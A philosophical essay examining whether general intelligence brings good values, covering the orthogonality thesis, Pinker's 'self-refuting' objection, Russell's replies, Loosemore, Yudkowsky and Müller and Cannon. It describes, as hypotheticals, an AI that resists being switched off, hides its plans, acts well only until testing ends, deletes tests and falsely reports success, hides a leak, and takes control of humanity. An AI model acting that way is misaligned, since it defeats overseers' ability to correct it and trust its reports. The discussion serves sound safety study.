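The argument from integration is more serious, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the one Mitchell drew. Even if general intelligence requires emotions and values, they need not be kind or moderate. Tyrants had emotions, a sense of self and an upbringing in human society, and they valued power. Mitchell's list of what human intelligence involves also includes a strong sense of autonomy, and a machine with that might be more likely to resist being switched off.

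Her claim is most convincing when applied to common sense. A climate control system that did not know what people eat, or how they respond to threats, could hardly carry out a plan against all of humanity. But this knowledge helps with almost any goal, and it would help the system carry out its plan.

Mitchell restated her view in her Quanta Magazine column, writing that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of an intelligence separate from goals, values, a sense of self and a particular social environment. She described Bostrom's orthogonality thesis as implying a superintelligence that has no goals of its own and waits for people to insert some. The thesis does not imply this, because it is as compatible with goals that develop gradually through training or upbringing as with goals that a programmer types in.

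In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review in June 2026, she argued that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have no body, no sense of self and others, and none of the deep concern that people usually have about the consequences of their actions. She linked these differences to the models' uneven performance, which she and others call "jagged". AI systems have earned gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad but have also made mistakes in primary school arithmetic. In one of her examples, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The small ones still count, so the answer is 190. Researchers at Apple reported in 2025 that every model they tested did substantially worse when a problem contained an irrelevant detail like this. Developers have since replaced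 those models, so the result is weak evidence about how often the newest ones make such mistakes.

Mitchell concedes more to machines in the 2026 essay than in the 2019 article, accepting that AI systems can sometimes replace human intelligence even though their own intelligence is not human. If a system with no body or concerns can win mathematics medals, at least some very demanding abilities require neither. Mitchell can reply that these systems' strange failures show what they lack. Her view is therefore partly testable. If systems without anything like human concerns become reliable across a wide range of unfamiliar real situations, her claim that general intelligence requires such concerns will look much less likely.

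### Aristotle on cleverness and practical wisdom

In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (Book VI, chapters 12 and 13), Aristotle distinguished cleverness from practical wisdom, either of which "intelligent" can mean. Cleverness is the ability to find and carry out the steps that lead to a goal, whatever the goal is. It deserves praise if the goal is noble but is mere cunning if the goal is base. Practical wisdom requires both cleverness and the right goal. According to Aristotle, people get the right goal from a good character, which they develop through upbringing and practice, and wickedness distorts their view of what is worth pursuing. He concluded that nobody can have practical wisdom without being good.

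He also thought nobody can be fully good without practical wisdom. He compared someone with kind impulses but no practical wisdom to a strong body that moves without being able to see and falls heavily.

Cleverness in this sense is close to instrumental effectiveness. A machine that took over the world to make paperclips would be extremely clever, but Aristotle would not call it practically wise. Critics of the takeover argument can reasonably use his distinction to deny that such a machine is wise, but not to argue that a very clever machine would become wise. He thought that good aims came from character and that more cleverness would only make a bad person more effective. Scholars still debate how much practical wisdom contributes to the choice of aims, but on all the usual readings, cleverness alone does not supply good ones.

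Aristotle and Mitchell agree that people acquire their values by growing up in a community, but they differ over what happens when that upbringing goes wrong. Aristotle described a clever person with bad aims, a possibility that Mitchell's argument does not rule out.

### Intelligence that endangers its possessor

The psychologist Robert Sternberg includes something like Aristotle's right target in his definition of intelligence. Psychologists often define intelligence as the ability to adapt to one's environment. In *A Theory of Adaptive Intelligence and Its Relation to General Intelligence* (2019) and the book *Adaptive Intelligence* (2021), Sternberg argues that IQ tests fail to measure this ability. Average IQ scores rose by about 30 points during the 20th century, yet people kept polluting the air and heating the climate they depend on. He reserves the term "adaptive intelligence" for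 the use of talent to serve the common good. By this standard, people act unintelligently when they destroy the conditions they need to live, even if they do it in ingenious ways.

Sternberg had earlier classed much of this as *wisdom*. According to Johnson and colleagues, his 1998 balance theory described wisdom as using knowledge and skill for the common good, by balancing one's own interests against those of others and the short term against the long term. A psychologist can therefore treat the same qualities as part of intelligence or as a separate virtue, and the choice does not change what anyone is likely to do.

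Whether a takeover is unintelligent by Sternberg's standard depends on whose conditions of life count. Killing everyone would ruin the conditions of human life, but a machine needs electricity and spare parts, not air and food. A system that killed everyone would also ruin itself if only people could run the power stations, but it might do very well if it could run the stations without help. A takeover is more clearly unintelligent if intelligence must serve the common good, but only because that definition already includes concern for others.

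Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, argues that a species that brings itself close to destruction may be in danger *because* it is intelligent, whereas Sternberg considers such a species to be failing to act intelligently. In what Klotz calls the existential risk paradox, general intelligence appears to be the only biological strategy that threatens the existence of the species that has it. For example, people used the same reasoning to develop quantum physics and nuclear weapons, and genetic engineering could produce new diseases as well as cure existing ones.

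Klotz's evidence comes from the history of life. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, while horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million, about 1,500 times as long. About 76% of species died out after an asteroid struck 66 million years ago. The animals that survived tended to be small and able to eat many kinds of food, and the studies he cites do not list intelligence among the traits that helped. He also cites a finding that larger-brained mammals face a greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters, but reports that birds with relatively large brains are less likely to die in a given period. A trait can help individuals survive while making their species more vulnerable.

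This evidence is too weak to show that general intelligence is harmful in the long run, and Klotz does not claim that it does. He compares one species, humans, with horseshoe crabs, a group of species that has survived, and leaves out the many simple creatures that died out early. Klotz acknowledges this survivorship bias. He also takes seriously the objection that only an intelligent species could deflect an asteroid. He replies that no species has yet prevented its own extinction this way, and that people seem to create new dangers faster than they learn to control them.

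The dispute about takeover requires a much weaker conclusion than the one Klotz explores. Humans are the standard example of general intelligence, and they built enough nuclear weapons to threaten their own civilisation. So a being can be generally intelligent, in the ordinary sense, and still put everything it values at risk. Klotz adds that even an AI with good goals might be dangerous, because its power to change the world could exceed its ability to predict the results. That would be a failure of foresight, an ability that helps with almost any goal. The paperclip maker has a different fault, because it foresees the results of its actions and does not mind them.

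### Whether judgement is a separate quality

In *Architectural Wisdom*, Chang (2026) argues that intelligence and wisdom are separate. Intelligence means looking for the best way to reach a given goal, while wisdom means asking whether anyone should pursue that goal at all. Chang compares intelligence without wisdom to taking painkillers for persistent back pain caused by an injury. The painkillers work, but the injury gets worse while the patient feels fine. He wants AI systems to have a separate layer that checks goals before the rest of the system pursues them. This layer would have to make explicit how far ahead the system considers consequences, whose interests it counts, and which losses would be irreversible.

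Of these checks, only the requirement to count other people's interests would conflict with the paperclip maker's goal of making as many paperclips as possible. Looking far ahead and avoiding irreversible losses would help it, since a factory that wrecked its only smelter for a quick gain would produce fewer paperclips in the end. The back patient has made this kind of mistake, because he wants to be healthy and is defeating his own aim.

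Chang considers the objection that wisdom is simply what a sufficiently intelligent system does. Such a system would think about the long term, affected people and irreversible damage because all of these affect its ability to achieve any goal. He calls this the intelligence-completeness thesis and gives several replies:

- A system with a fixed objective does not become able to question that objective by pursuing it harder.
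- If intelligence implied wisdom, Bostrom's orthogonality thesis would be false, and Chang holds that it is true.
- People can act wisely without thinking at the time. Odysseus had himself tied to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens when he heard them sing.
- Language models have become far more capable in the past three years, but they still flatter users and make things up.

Some of these replies are stronger than others. The claim about fixed objectives follows almost directly from how Chang defines intelligence, so it will not persuade someone who thinks that an intelligent system would question its objectives. The appeal to orthogonality will not persuade that person either, since they already deny the thesis. The Odysseus example shows that a good rule can replace thought at the moment of danger, although somebody had to think of the rope beforehand (Circe, in Homer).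 The persistence of flattery is more relevant evidence, because it suggests that more capable systems do not automatically care more about a user's real interests. But this evidence comes from current systems and can't show what a much more intelligent one would be like. Chang says that the boundary between the two qualities is blurred and that his paper contains no experimental tests.

Johnson and colleagues, including Mitchell, treat wisdom as a skill. They describe it as a set of strategies for problems that calculation can't settle because the values conflict, the future is too uncertain or the situation is too unfamiliar. Some of these strategies are rules of thumb, such as "avoid the worst-case scenario". Rules of thumb often conflict, so a wise person also needs ways to choose between them. Johnson and colleagues give the example of Daphne, a world-class cardiologist who does not understand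 a patient's symptoms. She could trust her own judgement or defer to a junior colleague who knows the patient's history better. She recognises the limits of her knowledge, asks the colleague, considers whether his knowledge applies to this unusual case and accepts his view. This kind of thinking about one's own thinking is called metacognition.

Most of these skills would help with almost any goal. In another of the article's examples, Ron, a political consultant, imagines that his candidate has lost the election and asks what could have caused the defeat. The technique would work equally well for a terrible candidate. But Johnson and colleagues add that most psychological models of wisdom also include concern for others and for the common good. They suggest that the skills and the concern might go together because even a purely self-interested person may do best by serving the common good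 when they deal with the same partners repeatedly or when their reputation matters.

This reason becomes weaker as an AI needs people less. An AI that depended on human customers, suppliers and engineers would have a strong incentive to keep their trust, but one that had gained decisive control over humanity would not need anyone's cooperation, and nobody could use its reputation against it. Wisdom would then have to lead to kindness for some reason other than self-interest. In a preprint of the article, Johnson and colleagues report that people with wiser metacognition tend to care more about the common good, and they hope that wise AI would too. They also leave open whether someone could use wise AI for malicious ends.

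The same preprint proposes that developers give AI systems the right reasoning strategies instead of trying to give them the "right" values. One suggested strategy is a bias towards inaction, so that a system holds back if an action risks harm according to any of several conflicting human norms. The proposal has practical advantages, since people disagree about values. But whether a system follows this strategy depends on its goals. It must already treat human norms as reasons to hold back, and a system whose only goal is to make paperclips has no such reason unless breaking those norms would mean fewer paperclips.

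Johnson speaks as if a mind could be extremely smart without being wise. In Warwick Business School's *Coding wisdom*, he says that nobody would hand the nuclear codes to the smartest person in the world if that person were a toddler. The article he wrote with Mitchell and others similarly describes AI as becoming "increasingly smart" without matching progress in wisdom. This is consistent with Mitchell's 2019 claim only if being smart in this sense falls short of general intelligence.

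### A fraudster, a servant and a mathematician

Bernard Madoff ran one of the largest frauds in history for decades, using new investors' money to pay earlier ones. He knew how markets worked and what wealthy people wanted to hear. His 150-year prison sentence in 2009 could count as evidence against his intelligence, so imagine instead a fraudster who never gets caught and dies rich and contented. Most people would call him intelligent but not wise. Yet he has everyday knowledge, reads other people accurately, makes careful trade-offs, and may even have reflected on his life and decided that he preferred the money.

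His case counts against the view that general intelligence brings decent values, because he has the emotions, sense of self and human upbringing that Mitchell emphasises. But it does not show that a paperclip maker is possible, because even a ruthless fraudster usually cares about his family, his comfort or the admiration of his friends. Many intelligent people have bad values, but hardly any highly intelligent people are devoted to a single pointless thing.

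The literal-minded servant could have either of two different faults. Chang imagines an AI agent that is told to clean up a software project. It deletes the tests that show whether the software works, removes inconvenient files and reports success. The agent may not have understood what its user wanted, in which case it lacks an ability and would probably do badly at many other tasks. Or it may have understood perfectly and wanted only to satisfy the wording. Workers in an industrial dispute sometimes follow every rule to the letter to slow work down, and people don't conclude that they are unintelligent. The damage alone does not show which fault the agent has. Asking it what the user would have wanted is a better test, provided that it answers honestly.

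The gifted mathematician proves theorems that no one else can prove, but can't tell when a colleague is joking or bored. People readily call her intelligent, so in everyday speech the word does not require every part of human-like judgement. This case doesn't contradict Mitchell's claim, which is about *general* intelligence, as opposed to the abilities of "narrow savants". Bostrom could respond similarly, since his definition of superintelligence also requires social skills. A machine with the mathematician's strengths and weaknesses could be dangerous if it designed weapons, but it would often misjudge how people would react. An AI that took control against human resistance would probably be more like the fraudster, because it would have to anticipate what people would do to stop it.

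## Whether a catastrophe would require the system to misunderstand its instructions

If someone asks a machine for paperclips and it covers the Earth in factories, it seems to have missed the point of the request. Many people think this is enough to dismiss the story. Their argument can be set out in four steps:

1. A superintelligence would understand what people mean by their instructions.
2. The system in the disaster stories would do such harm only if it misunderstood its instructions.
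3. So that system would have to be superintelligent and also unable to understand a simple request.
4. No system can be both, so the stories refute themselves.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy used the term "singularity paradox" for the apparent conflict in fearing that superintelligent machines will be too dumb to have common sense.

Premise 1 is close to true by definition, since a superintelligence would surely be far better than people at working out what others mean. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who accepts premise 1 and still takes the stories seriously has to reject premise 2.

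### Pinker's version

Steven Pinker made the best-known version of this argument in his book *Enlightenment Now*, which he adapted into a 2018 Popular Science article, *We're told to fear robots*. He distinguishes two kinds of robot disaster. In the older kind, machines want to dominate people. Pinker thinks this confuses intelligence with motives that natural selection happened to give humans. In the newer kind, which he compares to King Midas and the genie with three wishes, an AI carries out the goal people give it literally. An AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town. An AI told to maximise human happiness puts everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip, or rewires their brains so that they are happiest sitting in jars.

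Pinker calls these stories "self-refuting" because they depend on two assumptions that he finds absurd. One is that people are gifted enough to design an all-knowing, all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. The other is that the AI is brilliant enough to work out how to rewire brains but causes havoc through elementary misunderstandings. He writes that the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals "is intelligence", not an extra that engineers might forget to install, and that the same is true of the ability to work out what a speaker intends. He adds that a robot responds to "Kill the light" by shooting the lamp only in a television comedy.

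Pinker was blunter in a Quillette interview, *Steven Pinker* (2018). He said that a system that pursued paperclips and was oblivious to every other goal would be "artificially stupid", and that no technologically sophisticated society would invent it and put it in charge.

Pinker makes one objection about the machine and another about the people who build it. Even if the machine in the story is possible, he could still be right that nobody would be careless enough to build it.

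### Whether the argument fits Pinker's own definition

Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, defined intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and described the goals as "extraneous to the intelligence itself". The Popular Science article repeats this definition a few paragraphs before it discusses the dam. In 2020 Pinker told Stuart Russell that the orthogonality thesis was only a fancy name for David Hume's distinction between goals and intelligence.

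Pinker gave the definition again in an exchange of essays with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (Aaronson 2022, *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*), where he described intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". A basketball strategy can be intelligent for a team that wants to win and stupid for a team that wants to lose. The goal itself is neither intelligent nor unintelligent, and has to come from outside.

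By this definition, an AI that floods a town to hold the water level steady is not obviously stupid, because the flood may be the best available means if a steady level is its only goal. Pinker's partial answer, which he gave to Aaronson, is that "attain a goal" is shorthand for attaining several conflicting goals. A system that pursued one of its goals and wrecked the rest would be doing badly by its own standards. Pinker had described the worry about AI this way in 2015, as a fear that a system would be so clever at getting energy that it would trample on human safety, another of its programmed goals.

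This makes his statements consistent only for a system that already has human safety among its goals. His point about reading intentions has a similar limit, because an AI that did not share the operators' aims could use this ability to hide its plans from them.

Pinker discusses an AI that is told to maintain the water level behind a dam and floods a town. He cannot tell from the flood alone whether the AI is stupid, because that also depends on what its goals were. He can still argue that engineers would have given it the goal of protecting the town too, just as they design cars to brake as well as to go fast. That may be right, but it is a claim about how well engineers do their job.

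### Aaronson's sped-up Einstein

Pinker also doubts that the immensely capable AI in the stories makes sense. In a 2023 Harvard Gazette interview, *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?*, he called artificial general intelligence incoherent, like the idea of a "general machine". In his view, real intelligence is a set of methods for solving particular problems, so there are as many intelligences as there are goals and worlds.

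Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of general intelligence. Instead, he gave the example of an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said but thinks a thousand times faster, perhaps by simulating his brain neuron by neuron. If it started with what Einstein knew about physics in 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours. General relativity, which took Einstein another ten years, would take the AI under four days. Aaronson then added similar versions of the mathematician John von Neumann, Jane Austen and Pinker himself, all able to work with thousands of copies of themselves. He thought these AIs would count as superintelligent, even though they would still have to wait for people to carry out their experiments.

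Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". Einstein did less well in quantum physics, and in the early 1950s he thought that only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself. A faster Einstein would have given the same political advice sooner. Pinker also argued that searching through possible theories a thousand times faster would hardly help, because the number of theories grows exponentially with their complexity. Aaronson objected that this changed the example, since the simulated Einstein has the real Einstein's talent for finding good theories without searching through all the bad ones, as well as the extra speed.

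Aaronson's example shows that the idea of a system far more capable than any person is coherent, although it does not show that anyone can build one. It also supports premise 1, because a simulated Einstein would understand a request at least as well as the real one did. But whether he did what was asked would depend on what he wanted. Aaronson says people could go on enjoying their lives, assuming the AIs could not or did not want to prevent it.

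Pinker's own view of intelligence makes premise 1 harder to defend. If intelligence is a collection of separate abilities, an AI could be superb at brain chemistry and poor at understanding requests. He gave the Harvard Gazette an example of such a gap in ChatGPT. It could write the Gettysburg Address in the style of Donald Trump, but when he asked whether Mabel, who was alive at 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., was alive at noon, it answered that there was no information about noon.

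Pinker could reply that an AI with such gaps would be too clumsy to threaten humanity. This is plausible for a takeover against human resistance, but much less so for a flood, which requires only control of the gates.

### Knowing what people want and caring about it

The most common reply to the objection accepts that a superintelligence would understand its instructions perfectly. It goes as follows:

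1. What a system does depends on its goals as well as on what it knows.
2. Knowing what people want gives a system a reason to do it only if pleasing them is one of its goals or helps with one.
3. Developers give a system its goals, by writing them or through training, before it is superintelligent, and they can make mistakes.
4. When the system becomes intelligent enough to recognise the mistake, it does not automatically acquire the goal of correcting it.
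5. So a superintelligence could know that people would hate what it was doing and do it anyway.

The second step is familiar from human life. A fraudster knows very well that his investors want their money back.

In the fourth step, the system keeps a goal that it knows to be the result of a mistake. The mistake explains how the system came to have the goal, but knowing about it would change what the system does only if it cared about matching its designers' intentions. People often find this step harder to accept, because it seems odd for such a clever machine to keep such a goal, but they treat some of their own desires in a similar way. They know that they enjoy sugar because a taste for it helped their ancestors survive, and they don't conclude that they should enjoy only food that helps them survive.

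In the dam example, much depends on the system's goal. Suppose the controller aims to follow instructions as the operators mean them. They tell it to keep the water at 50 metres, but then a storm arrives, and the only way to hold that level is to open the gates fully and flood the town downstream. If the controller realises that nobody wants this, it lets the water rise a little and calls the operators. If it floods the town anyway, it must have misunderstood them or misjudged the consequences. Premise 1 of the objection then fails, because the controller was not intelligent enough to understand what they meant. Pinker is right about this kind of system, and making it more intelligent would also make it safer.

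Now suppose that training has instead given the controller the goal of keeping the gauge reading as close to 50 as possible. It knows that a flood would horrify the operators, but it opens the gates because its goal gives no weight to avoiding floods. It has understood everything, so premise 2 fails. A more intelligent version would be more dangerous because it could better predict how the operators might try to stop it.

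Russell made the same distinction in a recorded conversation with Pinker, the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell* (2020). He suggested that they stop using the word "intelligent", because Pinker seemed to apply it only to systems that always behave as people would wish. In that sense, an intelligent system is safe by definition, but someone still has to work out how to build one. AI researchers have usually built systems that optimise whatever objective people give them, and Russell used the paperclip story to illustrate what could happen if the objective was wrong. Pinker agreed that a very powerful optimiser with a single goal would be a menace, but added that it would be "self-evidently unintelligent", a label that would not make it less dangerous.

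The disagreement reached a larger audience in June 2023, at a debate in Toronto that Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023) describes as sold out. Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio argued that AI research poses an existential threat, and Melanie Mitchell and Yann LeCun argued that it does not. Mitchell claimed, among other things, that a machine smarter than people would know what they wanted. It probably would, but it might not act on that knowledge. Her 2019 argument that values develop together with general intelligence does not show that it would, since those values need not be kind.

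### One goal or many

Pinker objected that the frightening stories all involve a system with a single goal. Russell called this a "red herring" because a system's goals, however many it has, combine into a ranking of possible futures from best to worst, and the important question is whether people would rank those futures the same way.

Suppose that the dam controller has three goals: to keep the water near the target level, generate electricity and limit wear on the gates. It loses points for falling short on any of them, and it chooses the plan that loses the fewest points.

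| Plan | Water level | Electricity | Wear on gates | Total points lost | Effect on the town |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release water slowly | 6 | 2 | 1 | 9 | None |
| Release water quickly | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | Flooded |

The controller chooses to release the water quickly, which floods the town but saves three points. It has weighed its conflicting goals correctly, which is the ability that Pinker identifies with intelligence.

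The engineers can fix this by taking away 100 points for a flood, which brings the total for the fast release to 106. But they can only penalise harms they have thought of. Russell's example of one they might miss is a change in the colour of the sky. The sky's colour is never on anyone's list of important human values, because nobody is proposing to change it, but many people would be very upset if a machine turned the sky orange with pink stripes. Russell said in the Future of Life Institute conversation that an optimiser will typically push whatever its objective leaves out to an extreme if doing so helps with what the objective includes. He proposed building systems that are uncertain about what people want, so that they have a reason to find out, but he said this also raised many hard problems.

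### Whether people would be so careless

Pinker argued in 2015 that engineers would build in safeguards as they went along, with the same common sense they apply to table saws and food processors. He expected AI to improve slowly enough for people to correct it at every stage. If he is right, nobody will give a badly designed dam controller power over the gates, however intelligent it is.

Russell replied in the Future of Life Institute conversation that testing is less reliable than this suggests. Intel ran billions of test calculations on its Pentium chip and still missed an error in the chip's arithmetic. Testing an AI would be much harder, because the tests would have to cover all the ways the system could use the world to achieve its goals.

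Russell also described an argument he had had with LeCun on Facebook. LeCun said someone would have to be extremely stupid to put an incorrect objective into a powerful system and use it on a global scale. Russell asked about click-through, a measure of how often people click on what a social media site shows them. LeCun answered that Facebook had stopped optimising for it years ago because it was the wrong objective.

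This shows that a competent company can give a widely used system the wrong goal. But it also supports Pinker, because Facebook noticed the problem and changed the goal. The algorithm had no model of human beings, so it could hardly have tried to stop them from changing its goal. A superintelligence with the wrong goal would know what its testers hoped to see and might behave well until they had finished. Premise 1 therefore weakens Pinker's case for relying on tests, because good behaviour in a test reveals less about a system's goals when the system understands people better.

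Russell did not think it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He expected some early warnings, after which people would either solve the problem or severely restrict further development. He and Pinker disagreed largely about whether people needed to discuss such failures in advance to prevent them.

### Machines that doubt their own conclusions

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore argued in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014) that the machine in these stories contradicts itself. In one story, an AI is about to put everyone on a dopamine drip to make them happy. Its programmers protest that its reasoning can go wrong and that this plan is a perfect example. According to Loosemore, the AI would have to reply "I don't care" for the story to make sense.

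Loosemore concludes that such an AI would have to treat its own conclusions as beyond question, an assumption he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. But a superintelligence would know that many of its concepts are vague, that its probabilities may be wrong, that it often has to stop a search early for lack of resources, and that its designers might have made mistakes. Loosemore thinks it could not accept all this and still refuse to reconsider. He predicts that it would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to take more context into account. He argues that human minds already work this way, balancing many weak constraints at once instead of following a chain of strict logic.

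Loosemore's argument works well against an AI that is trying to make people happy in the sense its programmers intended. Such an AI has inferred that they would approve of the drips, and their protest is very strong evidence that they don't, so an intelligent system would change its mind. But if the AI's goal is simply to raise dopamine levels, it has made no inference about their approval. It correctly believes that the drips will raise dopamine levels. Humility about its own reasoning might lead it to check the dose again, but from the protest it learns only what the programmers had meant to build, which it may already have known.

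Loosemore also discusses a proposal to add code that makes the AI check its plans with its programmers. Yudkowsky had warned that an AI with the goal of satisfying its programmers might rewire their brains to be satisfied with anything. Loosemore found this odd, because an AI that is supposed to ask before it acts would break that rule by rewiring them first. He seems to have in mind a rule like "ask first, and stop if the answer is no", which forbids the AI to rewire anyone without asking, whereas Yudkowsky seems to mean one like "get as much approval as possible", which gives it a reason to do so. An AI that understood both rules perfectly would still follow only the one that training or programming had made it care about.

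In his 2015 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis proposed a safeguard that relies on the machine's understanding. He suggested choosing some admirable people who are dead, so that the AI can't manipulate them, and telling it to do nothing they would have seriously disapproved of. A superintelligence could presumably predict their disapproval very well. The proposal is a good answer to Russell's worry about incomplete lists, because nobody would have to list everything that matters, such as the colour of the sky. But it works only if the AI treats the instruction as binding, and its ability to predict disapproval does not guarantee that.

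### From written rules to learned goals

Pinker and Loosemore are right that a superintelligence would not destroy the world because it mistakenly took a request too literally. People who tell the paperclip story as a simple misunderstanding should tell it differently. The objection also means that anyone who warns of a takeover has to explain how the system would acquire a goal its makers did not want.

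Early explanations often relied on how hard it is to write a goal down. Yudkowsky, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, imagined a device called the Outcome Pump, which resets time until a specified outcome occurs. Its user is in a wheelchair and can't rescue his mother from a burning building, so he sets the device to move her as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish is safe unless it contains the whole of human morality.

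The Outcome Pump has no mind, so it can't misunderstand anyone. In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky complained that people were citing the story as proof that he had expected superintelligent machines to find human values hard to understand. He wrote that his point was about how much information it would take to specify what a machine should want.

Large language models have made this difficulty look smaller. Developers no longer try to write out a complete goal. They train the models on huge amounts of text, then on examples and ratings of good behaviour. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) discusses whether Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute should now be more optimistic, since OpenAI's GPT-4 seemed to follow instructions and respect moral limits fairly well. It explicitly does not claim that they thought AIs would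 fail to understand human values. If a model can tell from a plain description that flooding a town is unacceptable, then engineers, unlike the user of the Outcome Pump, don't need a separate rule for every disaster.

The examples used to train an AI can fit more than one goal. In a story that Loosemore quotes, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that was trained on pictures of smiling people so that it would promote happiness, but ended up with the goal of filling the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. The AI researcher Bill Hibbard objected that a system able to control the galaxy could surely tell a smiley face from a human face. It surely could, but the pictures might still have trained it to pursue smiles instead of happiness.

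A dam controller trained on ratings could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose that in every case with a high rating, the town stayed dry and the operators were pleased. The controller may have learned either to protect the town or to please the operators. Both goals lead to the same behaviour until the controller has a chance to please the operators by hiding a leak. Engineers can add examples in which it gets a low rating for hiding a leak, but only if the raters find out about the leak.

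People therefore disagree about whether good behaviour shows that a model cares about morality. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett considers the possibility that GPT-4 predicts human morality without caring about it. He finds it more plausible that its training worked and carried over to new situations in the natural way, although he accepts that this does not immediately show that smarter systems will be easy to align. GPT-4's behaviour is evidence against the idea that training usually produces bizarre goals. It is weaker evidence about a system that could take control, because GPT-4 never had that opportunity and because, in experiments, some later models have done things they could recognise as unwanted.

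Developers may not need to teach an AI everything that people value. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that they should aim for an AI that follows instructions in safe ways, and that the most important motivation is therefore to reject any option for "rogue behavior". This is a much narrower goal than teaching it all of human morality, and it leaves more room for error. An AI that controls a dam could have very strange preferences about water levels and still be safe if it was never willing to act on them against its operators' orders. Its engineers would still have to make it unwilling to do so, because it could understand the orders and disobey them anyway.

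## Whether the argument for takeover risk uses two meanings of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that an AI would need one kind of intelligence to escape human control and a different kind to go on pursuing whatever goal it happened to have. The usual case for worrying about superintelligence seems to work only because both kinds have the same name. They argue that it ignores the possibility of an AI questioning its own goals. An AI that understood its orders well enough to disobey them could presumably also examine its goals, and it might decide that some of them were foolish.

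An argument that uses a word in two senses can fail even if all its premises are true. Pitchers hold water, and every baseball team has a pitcher, but it does not follow that every baseball team has something that holds water.

### Two premises and two meanings

Müller and Cannon reconstruct the argument as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would not be able to control it.
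2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI is an existential risk for humanity.

They use "existential risk" mainly to mean a risk of human extinction. A takeover could leave people alive, but the same questions about intelligence would arise. They call premise 1 the singularity claim, after the "singularity", a supposed moment when AI development moves beyond human control. Premise 2 is the orthogonality thesis.

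Müller and Cannon think both premises are true if each is read in the right way. Premise 1 relies on Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which they take to mean more of the kind of intelligence people have. They call this general intelligence. Premise 2 relies on his definition of intelligence as means-ends reasoning. They call this instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways to reach a given goal without reflecting on the goal itself. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) also explains the orthogonality thesis as a claim about instrumental rationality.

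The second notion comes from decision theory. An agent assigns each possible outcome a utility, a number that represents how much the agent values that outcome. For each available action, it multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the results. It then chooses the action with the highest total. The calculation does not include a check on whether the utilities are sensible.

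Müller had complained in 2020 that Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who welcomes the singularity, both seem to treat intelligence as a single scale and discuss it very little. His paper with Cannon explains why this might matter. They summarise the difficulty in a grid, which looks roughly like this:

| | Could it have any goal? | Could it threaten humanity's existence? |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental intelligence | Yes | Doubtful |
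| General intelligence | Doubtful | Yes |

Müller and Cannon are right about the logic when they deny that whatever is true of instrumental intelligence must be true of general intelligence because general intelligence includes it. A good driver can drive to any destination, but a good driver at the wheel of the number 12 bus can't go just anywhere, because the job involves more than skill at driving. General intelligence might similarly include something that rules out certain goals. The argument for takeover risk therefore needs an extra premise, that nothing else in general intelligence rules out dangerous goals, and the dispute is about whether this premise is true.

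The reconstruction has another gap, unrelated to the word "intelligence". Even if a superintelligence could have any goal, it would be dangerous only if some of those goals led it to harm people. The instrumental convergence thesis usually fills this gap. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) notes that views about the risk from superintelligence frequently depend on both this thesis and the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon discuss convergence only later, when they ask whether instrumental intelligence could be dangerous enough.

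### If intelligence includes reflection on goals

One way to repair the argument is to use "intelligence" in the general sense in both premises. Premise 2 then means that a mind with every human mental ability, and more, could have any goal. Müller and Cannon find this hard to believe. People reflect on their goals when those goals conflict, and sometimes for ethical reasons. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could wonder whether it was a good way to live, and stop. A mind far superior to ours should be able to do the same.

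They consider four ways to resist this conclusion, and reject them all on the ground that people do sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. The mathematician Olle Häggström went through the same four possibilities in a reply, Häggström (2021), *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*:

- A superintelligence could not reflect on its goals. Häggström rules this out, because a superintelligence can by definition do any thinking that people can do.
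- It could reflect on them but would not. He expects it to reflect on its instrumental goals all the time, since choosing good means is a large part of intelligence. How often it would think about its final goal is an open question, and the answer may depend on its design.
- It would reflect on its final goal but never revise it. Häggström thinks this is nearly right, apart from some special situations.
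- It would revise its goal but not act on the new one. He rules this out too, because by a system's goal he means whatever its actions aim at.

The human examples show that a generally intelligent being can revise its goals, but to refute premise 2 in this sense, Müller and Cannon would have to show that any sufficiently intelligent being would give up a dangerous goal. They take the orthogonality thesis to deny any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals, but Bostrom's wording denies only that intelligence determines an agent's final goals. In his reply, *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), Dung accepts that a superintelligence could probably reconsider its goal, and might even write excellent papers on ethics, but says that it might have no motive to change the goal.

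### Judging a new goal by the old one

Häggström explains why a superintelligence would rarely have such a motive. Suppose something prompts a paperclip maker to wonder whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. His argument goes as follows:

1. To decide whether to switch, it needs a standard for comparing the two goals.
2. It has not switched yet, so its standard is still the number of paperclips.
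3. In most situations, keeping its goal will lead to more paperclips than switching.
4. So in most situations, it will keep its goal.

This is the reasoning behind goal preservation, one of Bostrom's five instrumental goals.

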